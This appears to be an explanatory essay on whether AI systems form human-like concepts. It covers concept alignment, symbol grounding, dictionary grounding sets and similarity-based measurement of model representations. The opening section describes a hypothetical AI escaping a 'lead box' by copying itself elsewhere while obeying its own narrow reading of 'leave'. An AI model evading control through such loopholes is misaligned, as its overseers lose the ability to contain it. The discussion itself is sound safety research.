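# Human-like concepts in machine learning: shared primitives, shared relationships and AI safety

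## Why would it matter whether an AI has human-like concepts?

An instruction to an AI, such as "stay within this lead box", works only if the AI has roughly the same concepts as the people giving the instruction. Researchers study how closely the concepts in machine learning systems match people's, how to measure the match, and whether training can improve it. They draw on psychologists' long-running work on how people form concepts, and on AI safety, where the worry is that a capable system will follow an instruction as it understands it and do something nobody wanted.

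The lead box comes from a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on how to control a powerful AI. For the rule against leaving the box to work, the AI has to draw the boundaries of "box" and "leave" where people do. Suppose it copies its program onto a computer in the next room. Most people would call that leaving, but an AI that applied "leave" only to the hardware it runs on would have escaped without breaking the rule as it understood it. Its owners could also forbid copying or influencing anything outside, but "copying", "influencing" and "outside" need boundaries too.

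Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered feedback, as Kaj Sotala (2015) recounts in *Concept Safety*. People would tell the AI which actions were good or bad, and it would work out the concept for itself. They doubted that this would be reliable. Human children generalise well from a few corrections partly because they share a genetic design with the adults correcting them. A child's idea of sharing, for instance, owes something to an inborn disposition to return favours, which the AI would probably lack. Any finite list of corrections fits many different concepts, so the AI could learn one that differs from ours in cases the corrections didn't cover.

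### Concepts, vectors and values

A concept is a mental or learned category that supports inferences about the things it groups together. Someone who recognises an animal as a bird can expect it to fly off, even if they have never seen that bird before. Few everyday concepts have a definition that settles every case. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others. A penguin counts as a bird, for example, but people take longer to classify it as one.

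A neural network has no list of definitions either. When it processes a word or a picture, it produces an internal state, usually a long list of numbers, which is its representation of that item. Mathematicians call such a list a vector. A vector of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the geometry works the same way. Imagine a tiny network that represents "dog" as (4, 1), "wolf" as (3, 1) and "teapot" as (1, 4). The straight-line distance from dog to wolf is 1, and from dog to teapot about 4.2, so for this network a dog is much more like a wolf than like a teapot. Researchers often measure the angle between two vectors instead, using its cosine:

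$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Here it is 0.997 for dog and wolf, and 0.47 for dog and teapot.

A network learns these numbers during training. Sotala's post gives the example of a network that learns to tell valid sentences from invalid ones. It has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject the same sentence with "her", so encoding gender somewhere helps. As a result, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and adding that difference to many male words lands near their female counterparts.

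A direction in the space can therefore stand for a concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted such directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including honesty and deception. For each pair, large language models wrote stories that started from the same setup and differed only in which pole they showed. The researchers ran the stories through smaller models, averaged the internal vectors for each pole, and subtracted one average from the other. They used the cosine to check whether the resulting directions were stable. Two directions built from separate batches of eight stories per pole had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, while those built from the two halves of the full set of 1,000 had a cosine above 0.99.

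Scherbakov and colleagues also point out that the direction found for a concept depends on which opposite it is contrasted with, so there may be no single "honesty" vector to find. A stable direction shows that the model can distinguish two sets of stories, but the model may not classify hard cases, such as a technically true but misleading answer, as people do.

People use concepts to decide what counts as theft or harm, and values to judge how bad it is. Two jurors can share the concept of theft and disagree about how bad it is, while two people who both want to avoid harm can disagree about whether an insult is harm. An AI could understand "harm" exactly as people do and be indifferent to it, so human-like concepts are not enough for good behaviour. The safety argument is the weaker claim that an AI without them will have trouble identifying what people value, and therefore trouble pursuing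 it, which is what value alignment requires.

Concepts and values are hard to separate. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that human values are themselves a kind of concept: they group situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and those situations come to matter for their own sake. The paper's evidence includes an agent that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Atari games. In Space Invaders, the agent represented game states as similar when they promised similar future reward, even if they looked different on the screen, and it kept apart states that looked alike but differed in value. One game-playing agent is weak evidence for a theory of human values, but it does suggest that a system's rewards shape the concepts it forms. This is a problem for any plan to install the concepts first and the values afterwards.

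### How the safety question arose

According to the abstract of Sotala's "Concept learning for safe autonomous AI", an autonomous AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define formally. Sotala first set out the problem in this paper, written for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. He was then a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI and reproduces the abstract in *New paper*.

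Some early readers were confused about how you could specify a concept that you cannot define. In the comments under his announcement, *My new paper*, Sotala explained that by a definition he meant a set of necessary and sufficient criteria. Specifying a concept could mean something looser, such as building a system that learns the concept without those criteria. One commenter compared this to teaching somebody about the moon by pointing at it instead of describing it.

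Sotala was hopeful because the evidence he reviewed suggested that the brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. If engineers could build an AI that used similar ones, it might learn similar concepts without anyone having to write down what "well-being" means.

The abstract also names four obstacles. Human thought depends on having a body, and it carries leftovers from evolution. Many concepts are social, so a learner working alone may never acquire them. Finally, someone has to compare the concepts of people and AI systems to find out whether the method worked. The draft abstract called the first three "complications", until a commenter objected that the paper itself treated them as core problems. Sotala agreed, and the final version uses "major challenges" instead. The commenter seems right, because if concepts depend heavily on bodies and social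 life, copying the brain's learning rules would not be enough to give an AI human-like concepts. The AI would be applying those rules to different experiences.

The first of Sotala's "Concept Safety" posts, from April 2015, added a second reason for hope. For a given task and a given kind of data, there may be one best way to organise the data, so people and machines might form the same concepts even if they learn in quite different ways. When a commenter called this close to a mathematical necessity, Sotala replied that it also requires assuming that the same organisation is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He thought the first assumption was probably false if taken literally. The second seemed to him true for some tasks, such as combining sight and touch, but not for recent ones like abstract mathematics.

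He also granted that word vectors unsurprisingly reflect how people see the world, since they come from text that people wrote, and that an AI that learned on its own from other data might not. He still found the result mildly encouraging, because feedback from people contains implicit human concepts in much the same way, and a learner might extract them.

The research programme that came out of this has three steps:

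1. Build AI systems that learn concepts similar to human ones.
2. Check the similarity, for which Sotala suggested comparing an AI's representations with brain scans.
3. Train for more of it, by adding a requirement that a classifier fitted to human brain activity should also recognise the groupings inside the AI.

The other two steps are guesswork without the second, because an AI can behave well on every training example while using a quite different concept. Sotala wrote three more posts, and the series page, *Concept Safety* (2019), presents concepts as tools for achieving values. Two of the posts discuss alien concepts, which an AI uses but people do not have.

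On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced awards to 37 research teams out of almost 300 proposals. The awards totalled about $7 million, which came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, as Tegmark (2015) reported in *And the winners are…*. Sotala received $20,000 for a project called "Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning", which Kumar (2016) describes in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*. Sotala's premise was that an AI must understand human values in order to respect them, and that understanding them requires concepts similar to people's. He proposed to review the literature and to apply deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to "moral concepts", the concepts through which people define their moral values. He later wrote that he had not been sure how to test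 the general idea and had not got very far with it.

### Concepts before values

Academic researchers took up the same argument several years later. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that trying to align an AI's values with ours is premature until the AI understands the world through the same concepts we do. They call this concept alignment. They presented the paper at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

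In their clearest example, an adult pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches. The child believes the tall glass holds more juice because the child does not yet have the concept of volume. The two will struggle to agree on a fair division, even if both want equal shares. More talk about fairness would not help, and a child who sincerely promised to share equally would still pour the wrong amounts.

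Rane and colleagues' machine examples are more mixed. One is an image classifier that learned to label photographs "wolf" when there was snow in the background. The researchers who built it made it bad on purpose by choosing training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow, so it shows that such a mistake is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. Another is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, on Rane and colleagues' account, it had no concept of somebody crossing the road away from a crosswalk. That failure happened in actual use, but the car seems to have lacked a human category rather than used a different one in its place.

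An AI system could use words correctly without having human-like concepts. Rane and colleagues explain why with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language cry "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and all of these fit what the linguist has seen. People manage to understand each other because they can assume that other people have similar bodies and experiences. Rane and colleagues think that an AI should face a higher standard of proof, because nobody can assume this about it. They have the same doubt about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and training favours the kind they prefer. This is the closest method in practice to the feedback scheme for the lead box. It works on behaviour,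 and they point out that its effect on the model's concepts is unclear.

The strictest version of their demand would be too strict, since people do not meet it either. One person hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one, another thinks of a sour green one, and they still understand each other. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives an example with current AI systems. A user asks for a poster that is more "visually appealing for a five-year-old", meaning less text and bolder shapes, and the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings are reasonable. Human colleagues also often attach different attributes and priorities to the same words, and they sort it out by talking. A mismatch over a poster can be fixed in another draft, but there may be no chance to correct one over the lead box, so a degree of mismatch that is harmless in one job could be unacceptable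 in another.

### Primitives and relationships

Two systems could have "the same concepts" in two senses. Sotala treats concepts as points or regions in a space, where higher-level concepts are defined at least partly by lower-level ones. The systems could therefore share primitives, the basic elements, such as sensory qualities, from which other concepts are supposed to be built. They could also share the relationships between concepts, meaning which concepts lie close together and which fall under others.

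Shared primitives and shared relationships can each occur without the other. A person blind from birth can learn relationships among colours, such as that orange lies between red and yellow, without having seen any of them. In the juice example, the child and the adult see the same two glasses, with the same heights and widths, but relate height to amount differently. Rane and colleagues want both kinds of match. They hold that a shared conceptual structure should count as mutual understanding, and they also want the AI's words to be grounded, meaning connected to something other than more words, such as sight or touch.

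The difference also matters for measurement. Rotating the three toy vectors from earlier by 90 degrees moves dog to (−1, 4), wolf to (−1, 3) and teapot to (−4, 1). Every coordinate changes, but every distance and cosine stays the same. If the first number used to track how furry a thing is, it no longer does. So even if the distances between concepts match perfectly in two systems, we can't tell from that alone whether the systems built those concepts from the same elements. Two systems with the same elements can also have different concepts as neighbours, for example if one system gives an element ten times the weight.

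## Can concepts be built up from primitives such as the senses?

Two systems can share the primitives of their concepts only if concepts have primitives. The best-known argument that some concepts must have them is that a dictionary explains words with other words, so a reader who knows none of the words learns nothing from it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagined having to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already spoke another language might just manage it, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, because they could guess what people were likely to write about. But a person with no first language would only ever be led from one meaningless string of characters to another.

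The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad was writing about the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. But he added in a footnote that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not solve the problem, and a language model trained only on text is in a similar situation.

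Harnad's solution was that some words get their meaning from the senses. Someone who sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, they also need a detector that keeps only the features separating horses from mules, donkeys and everything else. The word "horse" names whatever sets off that detector. Once a person has grounded "horse" and "stripes" this way, they can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes", and could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one.

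### How many words need grounding?

If a few grounded words can support the rest, it should be possible to count them. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a group that included Harnad, turned this into a problem about networks. They drew an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. Suppose a reader already knows a set of words $U$. One round of looking things up adds every word whose definition contains only known words:

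$$R(U) = U \cup \{v : \text{every word in the definition of } v \text{ is in } U\}$$

The reader repeats this until a round adds nothing new. If they end up with the whole dictionary, $U$ is a grounding set. Here is a cut-down version of the toy dictionary in the paper:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| not | not |
| thing | thing |
| good | not bad |
| bad | not good |
| light | not dark |
| dark | not light |
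| eatable | good |
| fruit | eatable thing |

A reader who starts with "not", "thing", "good" and "light" learns "bad", "dark" and "eatable" in the first round, and "fruit" in the second. Three words would not have been enough, because the dictionary has four separate circles of definitions and the reader has to know a word in each. "Not" and "thing" each lead back to themselves, "good" and "bad" lead to each other, and so do "light" and "dark".

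Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that this holds for any dictionary: a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. If the reader knows no word in some circle, they can't learn any of its words, because the definition of whichever came first would use another word in the circle that they don't know yet. If they know a word from every circle, they can always learn another word, as long as any remain. Tracing back repeatedly from an unknown word to an unknown word in its definition can't go in a circle, so it must end at a word whose definition uses only known words.

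Real dictionaries have vast numbers of overlapping circles, and finding the smallest set of words that breaks them all is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) made the search manageable by first removing every word that appears in no definition, then every word that this leaves unused, and so on. In the toy dictionary, "fruit" goes first and then "eatable". They called the remaining words the kernel and searched it with optimisation software.

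| Dictionary | Words (commonest meaning only) | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The figures for the two larger dictionaries are near the minimum but may not be exact. In all four dictionaries, about one and a half percent of the words are enough to define the others. In practice, a reader would need to know more than these words, because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored grammar, word order, small words such as "if" and "of", and all but the most common meaning of each word.

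The words themselves don't look much like names for sensations. Most of the kernel is a dense core, in which definitions lead from every word to every other, with small clusters of words around it. People learn the core words youngest and use them most, as one might expect of a foundation, but they are less concrete than the words in the surrounding clusters and about as concrete as ordinary words outside the kernel. Every smallest set mixes words from the core with words from the clusters, and each dictionary has a huge number of these sets. We can conclude from the graph that a small stock of grounded words could be enough, but not which stock people use, or whether they learn words this way at all.

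### Four proposals about the primitives

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard looked for meanings that no simpler words can explain and that every language can express. Wierzbicka's first list, in 1972, had 14 of these semantic primes, and the list now has 65. It includes "I", "someone", "good", "want", "know", "because" and "not". To lie to somebody, on Wierzbicka's account, is roughly to say something to them that you know is not true, because you want them to think it is true, and people think it is bad to do this. "See" and "hear" are primes, but "red" is not, and Wierzbicka explains it through things that people everywhere have seen, such as blood and fire. (The makers of HowNet, a Chinese and English dictionary, used a longer hand-picked list of basic units for a similar purpose.)

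In 1999, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the senses a much larger part, proposing that thinking reuses the brain systems for perception and action. Someone who has met many dogs has stored traces of how they look, how they bark, how their fur feels, and of throwing a ball for one to fetch. Thinking about dogs means re-running some of these traces, which Barsalou called perceptual symbols. The selection depends on the occasion, so a person worried about a noise at the gate re-enacts a different dog from one who misses a childhood pet. In an experiment by Barsalou, Diane Pecher and René Zeelenberg, people confirmed that a blender can be loud slightly faster after a question about another sound than after one about a taste, as if changing senses took time. Logical words are harder for this theory to explain. Barsalou describes "not" roughly as simulating a scene, comparing it with the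 one in front of you, and finding that they don't match.

Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts instead from quality dimensions, such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. Some dimensions are inseparable. Nothing can have a hue without a brightness, so hue, brightness and saturation (how far a colour is from grey) form a single domain, colour. Hues form a circle, from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, although the wavelengths of light lie on a line. The dimensions therefore describe human experience, and another species or a machine might organise the same light differently.

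In this theory, a property such as "blue" is a region of a domain, and natural properties are convex regions. If two shades are both blue, then so is every shade between them. In symbols, a region $C$ is convex when

$$x, y \in C \;\Rightarrow\; t x + (1-t) y \in C \quad \text{for every } 0 \le t \le 1$$

We should expect concepts to be convex if people classify by typical examples, as Rosch's work suggests they often do. Suppose someone remembers one typical shade for each colour word and gives every new shade the name of the nearest one. The shades closer to typical blue than to typical green all lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. "Blue" is the region on the blue side of every such boundary, and a region formed this way is always convex. The linguist Gerhard Jäger tested this prediction in 2010 on colour names from 110 unwritten languages and found that the categories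 were close to convex. The concept "apple" combines regions from several domains: colours from red to green, roundish shapes, and tastes from sweet to sour.

Gärdenfors also suggests that the hard part of learning a new concept is often acquiring the dimension it needs. The child in the juice example, who thinks the taller glass holds more, has not yet separated volume from height. If Gärdenfors is right, children do not begin with all their primitives, and an AI might acquire some that people never do.

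The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that children begin with a few systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, agents, number and places. Infants only a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, or when a hidden object seems to have vanished. These infants appear to have a concept of an object that includes the parts they can't see, so the concept fits poorly in a list of sensory qualities.

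Infants have some core knowledge of number, but it does not give them the concept "seven". Fei Xu and Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16, but not from 12. Infants can also keep exact track of up to about three objects. The psychologist Susan Carey proposes that children first memorise the counting words as a meaningless rhyme, spend many months working out what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and then realise that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. On this account, the concept comes partly from core knowledge and partly from a list of words that were not grounded when the child learned them.

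These proposals address different questions. Wierzbicka and Goddard ask how to explain a word, while Barsalou asks what happens in the brain when somebody uses it, so both could be right. But many of the proposed primitives are not sensory, including "because", "want" and "object", which recur in some form in several of these programmes.

### Concepts that resist being taken apart

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the whole search was a mistake, because almost no concept has a definition. In "Against Definitions" (1980), Fodor and three colleagues examined standard examples such as "kill", which linguists had analysed as "cause to die". The two don't mean the same thing. If someone poisons a guest on Saturday and the guest dies on Sunday, the poisoner caused the guest to die on Sunday by poisoning them on Saturday, but it is strange to say that the poisoner killed the guest on Sunday by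 poisoning them on Saturday. Fodor and his colleagues also looked for signs that people break such words down into definitions when they understand a sentence, and found none.

Fodor's favourite example was the verb "paint". Defining it as "cover a surface with paint" fails because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders has not painted them. Adding that a person must do the covering on purpose also fails, because a painter who dips a brush into the tin covers it with paint on purpose but does not paint it. Each repair leads to another counterexample, even though "paint" is a fairly simple word.

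Some concepts have definitions. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls a London judge telling the jury that the crime of receiving stolen goods has three conditions: the accused had the property, somebody else had stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. Lawyers and scientists write definitions to settle cases. When astronomers voted to change their definition of a planet in 2006, Pluto no longer counted as one. Few everyday concepts have definitions like these. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". Games resemble one another in many overlapping ways, but no list of features fits all games and only games.

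Fodor concluded that most everyday concepts are themselves primitives. He also believed that the only way to learn a concept was to assemble it from simpler ones, so he had to say that most of them are innate. Critics pointed out that this seemed to include "carburettor". It is easier to give up the assumption that a concept with parts must have a definition. In an experiment that Hampton describes, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made each category by distorting a random pattern of nine dots. People learned the categories easily, and later classified the original patterns correctly even if they had never seen them. They must have used the positions of the dots somehow, but they had no definition to use. Gärdenfors's regions have parts in this looser sense, as do the representations in a neural network.

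Looser parts, such as typical examples, can be hard to combine. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the example of a pet fish. A typical pet is something like a dog or a cat and a typical fish something like a salmon, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish. Nobody could work this out from the two typical examples alone, so people probably also draw on what they know about actual pet fish. Resemblance can also mislead. Children insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look and behave like a cat. They seem to rely on a small theory about what makes an animal the kind it is, rather than on resemblance.

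Brain injuries test Barsalou's proposal more directly. If the concept of a hammer is a re-enactment of seeing and using one, people who lose the ability to use a hammer should lose the concept, or much of it. Shea reports that some patients without the relevant motor abilities can still name a hammer in a picture and say what it is for. This counts against the claim that concepts are only sensory and motor re-enactments. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that people often use such re-enactments when they think, for which Shea finds plenty of evidence.

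### Colour without sight, and justice without a picture

People blind from birth know a great deal about colour, which ought to be the best case for sensory primitives because it is hard to see what else "red" could be made of. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked people to judge how similar colours were, given only their names. The judgements of people blind from early in life formed something close to the usual colour wheel. In 2021, Judy Sein Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested what blind people know about the colours of objects. Their blind participants agreed less with sighted people about which colour a particular thing has, but understood why things have the colours they do as well as sighted people did. For instance, they understood that two stop signs will probably match and two cars may not, and they applied this kind of reasoning to invented objects that nobody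 had described to them.

Blind people must have learned most of what they know about colour from talking to other people. But they can't pick the red shirt out of a pile. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept this exception in their own account, because nobody can learn a new sensation from a definition. So people can pass on the structure of colour concepts through language, but not the sensation. However, blind people are an imperfect model of a machine that has only text. They have touch, hearing, a body and a social life, and they may understand "similar" or "between" partly through these.

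Even people with perfect sight have no picture of justice, and no sight or sound is common to all just acts. Researchers who want to ground such concepts have therefore looked beyond the five senses.

- **Emotion.** Stavroula-Thaleia Kousta, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues found in 2011 that abstract words carry more emotion, on average, than concrete ones. A child who gets the smaller slice of cake knows how unfairness feels long before they can define it.
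- **Social experience.** Anna Borghi and colleagues argue that people depend on others more when they learn abstract words, because the examples look so different from one another. The child hears adults call one thing fair and another unfair, argues about it, and is sometimes overruled. Hampton similarly places most everyday word meanings in a social world, where custom decides what counts as correct.
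- **Metaphor.** George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed in 1980 that people understand abstract matters through physical ones. Justice is a pair of scales, and a wrong is a debt that somebody has to pay.

None of these is enough alone. People get angry about many things that are not unjust, and the scales help only someone who already knows that their balance is relevant to justice and their brass is not. Together they might account for much of the concept, but then "primitives such as the senses" has to include feelings, other people's corrections and the language itself. Attaching a camera and a microphone to an AI would therefore help ground "zebra" much more than "justice", and the concepts that matter most for safety, such as "harm" and "consent", are more like "justice".

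### Can text alone give words meaning?

Companies have now trained language models on something like the whole library, which makes Harnad's thought experiment practical. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning, whatever its size. It imagines two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and answers in place of one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut or anything else the messages are about. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when asked for something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

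Language models give sensible answers to questions like that, so this prediction has not held up well. The argument about meaning does not depend on the prediction. If the octopus were shown a coconut and a rock, it would not know which one the word "coconut" refers to.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that picking out objects is a smaller part of meaning than this argument assumes. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious object to pick out, and an "aphid-sized accordion" does not exist, but everybody understands the words. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house, and they would still be stamps, because what makes something a stamp is its relation to paying, letters and delivery. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept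 gets its meaning mainly from its relations with other concepts. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a model that learns to predict the text may recover many of these relations. The octopus may therefore have much of the concept of a coconut, even though it doesn't know what one looks like.

Relations alone might fit more than one world. For example, people on a mirror image of the Earth would write mirror-image books. Apart from the direction of the print and the results of a few physics experiments, their books would match ours, although "left" in them would mean our right. However much it read, the octopus could not tell which of the two worlds the islanders lived in. Seeing one example of a left hand would be enough to settle it.

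*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a real experiment along these lines by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models small grids made of text characters, with a few examples matching positions to direction words. The largest model, GPT-3, could then use related words without being given examples of them, even when the researchers had rotated the grid. It also did well at matching colour names to the numeric codes that screens use, but web pages list many of these codes, so the rotated grids are better evidence. They suggest that the model had learned the relations among the direction words from text and needed only a few examples to apply them to something new. This resembles the dictionary result, in which a small number of grounded words supports the others.

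A character grid is still text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know what could connect a model's vectors to the world itself. They separate five things that researchers call grounding. A word can be linked to sensory representations, to other words, to a database of facts, or to a shared understanding between two speakers. All of these connect one representation with another. Only the fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation with the thing it is about. They propose two conditions for it:

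1. The internal state carries information about something in the world, through some chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

A brain cell that evolved to detect edges can be mistaken, because detecting edges is its function. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken, since nothing selected it to carry that information. For language models, they argue, the causal link to the world runs through the people who saw it and wrote about it. Selection comes most clearly from fine-tuning, in which developers reward accurate answers, so internal states that help the model get facts right survive because of how the world is. More tentatively, they think predicting text may be enough in narrow areas. For example, networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have formed internal states that track the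 pieces on the board.

If these are the right conditions, a model doesn't need senses or a body to meet them, and having both wouldn't guarantee that it did. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have extremely rich links between words and sensations, but it would have only recordings, just as a language model has only text, so the two differ in how much information about the world they receive. Harnad also thought that cause and effect link sensory representations to objects, so the disagreement is mainly over whether the chain of causes may run through other people's writing.

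Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still thinks that it may not. He is surprised by how well ChatGPT does without direct sensory grounding, and suspects that regularities in language, visible only at very large scale, partly make up for this. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the condition about selection. A frog whose eyes don't track flies goes hungry, so its own survival ties its detectors to flies. A language model succeeds when a human rater likes its answer, so its connection to the world depends on the rater's. It seems too strong to conclude from this that models have no grounding at all, since people depend on others in the same way when they talk about quarks or ancient cities. But the argument does identify a weakness, because a rater can reward only what seems true to them, and where they are wrong, training selects for their mistake. The objection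 has less force when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof checks.

Researchers still disagree. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question about text-only models is becoming less important in practice, because developers now train many models on images and sound, and some on robot movements. In these robot systems, training favours internal states that help bring about a particular result in the physical world, which is closer to the frog's case.

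Even fully solving the grounding problem would not guarantee human-like concepts. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a blog post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's internal states might refer to the world but divide it up in ways that people don't. Similarly, the frog's detector responds to small dark moving things, but philosophers still argue over whether it represents flies, food or moving specks.

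## How can the concepts of a person and a machine be compared?

Researchers mostly compare a person's concepts with a model's by checking whether the concepts are related in the same way in both. They can't compare the concepts number by number, because no particular brain cell corresponds to any particular number in a model's vector. If people think a dog is more like a trout than like a car, researchers check whether the same is true in the model, and they repeat this for many other objects. This requires a great many human judgments and a way to score how closely the two sets of relationships match.

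### Asking people what is similar

The simplest method is to ask people how similar two things are, say on a scale from 0 to 10. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, describe how researchers compared people's ratings for pairs of colours with ratings from GPT models, which were given the codes that screens use for those colours. Ratings work well for a few colours, but one person's 7 may be another person's 4, and a set of 1,854 objects has about 1.7 million pairs. In a faster method, the multi-arrangement task, people drag pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses 20 people's arrangements of 118 photographs.

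The odd-one-out task measures similarity without a rating scale. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which shows which pair they think is most similar. The third picture affects which features matter. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair as foods if the third picture is a table. If the third picture is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead. When the pictures show a tomato, a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw both. Each object appears in many random triplets, so the measured similarity of two objects doesn't depend on a single context.

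Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 objects with 26,107 photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) includes 4.70 million judgments collected online from 12,340 people, who were shown three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. The judgments cover less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three objects.

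THINGS contains only objects that can be photographed, so it leaves out concepts such as "harm" and "consent". The human participants judged photographs without captions, but researchers often give language models only the words, so the models lack details such as how red the tomato in the picture is. The participants also decided for themselves what "similar" meant. A carrot and a traffic cone, for example, look alike but have little else in common. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* addresses this by telling people whether to judge the objects' appearance, their use or the context in which they occur.

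### Turning choices into dimensions

Millions of choices are hard to interpret directly. Zheng and colleagues developed a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which gives every object a vector. Each number in the vector is the amount of some quality that the object has, and it can't be negative. The similarity of objects $i$ and $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{f} x_{if}\,x_{jf}$$

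where $x_{if}$ is the amount of quality $f$ in object $i$. Two objects are therefore similar if they both have a lot of the same qualities. When people see $i$, $j$ and $k$, the method assumes that they choose $i$ and $j$ as the closest pair with probability

$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

Suppose there are only two qualities, redness and suitability for throwing, and the tomato scores (2, 1), the lipstick (2, 0) and the rock (0, 2). The similarity is 4 for the tomato and lipstick, 2 for the tomato and rock, and 0 for the lipstick and rock. The formula predicts that about 87% of people will pick the rock as the odd one out, 12% the lipstick, and under 2% the tomato.

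In practice nobody tells the computer about redness. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{\text{trials}} \log P(\text{the pair people chose}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}$$

The sum of logarithms shrinks as the predictions improve, and the term with $\lambda$ is a penalty that pushes unnecessary numbers towards zero. This penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the dimensions readable. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every $S_{ij}$ the same, so without these restrictions the problem would have infinitely many equally good solutions, most of them with dimensions that mix unrelated qualities.

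Zheng and colleagues fitted vectors of 90 numbers to 1.45 million choices. They discarded the dimensions that had shrunk almost to zero, which left 49, and a typical object used 14 of these. They interpreted each dimension by looking at the objects that scored highest on it. Some dimensions were categories, such as animals and food, and others were materials or colours, such as metal and red. The researchers checked these interpretations by predicting each dimension from features that other people had listed for the same objects. The median correlation was 0.58, so the interpretations are reasonable but approximate.

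These dimensions should not be treated as the primitives of human thought. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the fit from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which only about 39 matched closely between any two runs. Hebart and colleagues got 66 from the larger set of choices, partly because mixed dimensions split, for example into "plant-related" and "green". They had predicted roughly this number from smaller samples and expect little further growth. But the fit can only find qualities that affect choices among these objects, and people know many things about a tomato that never affect which picture they pick.

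### The human ceiling

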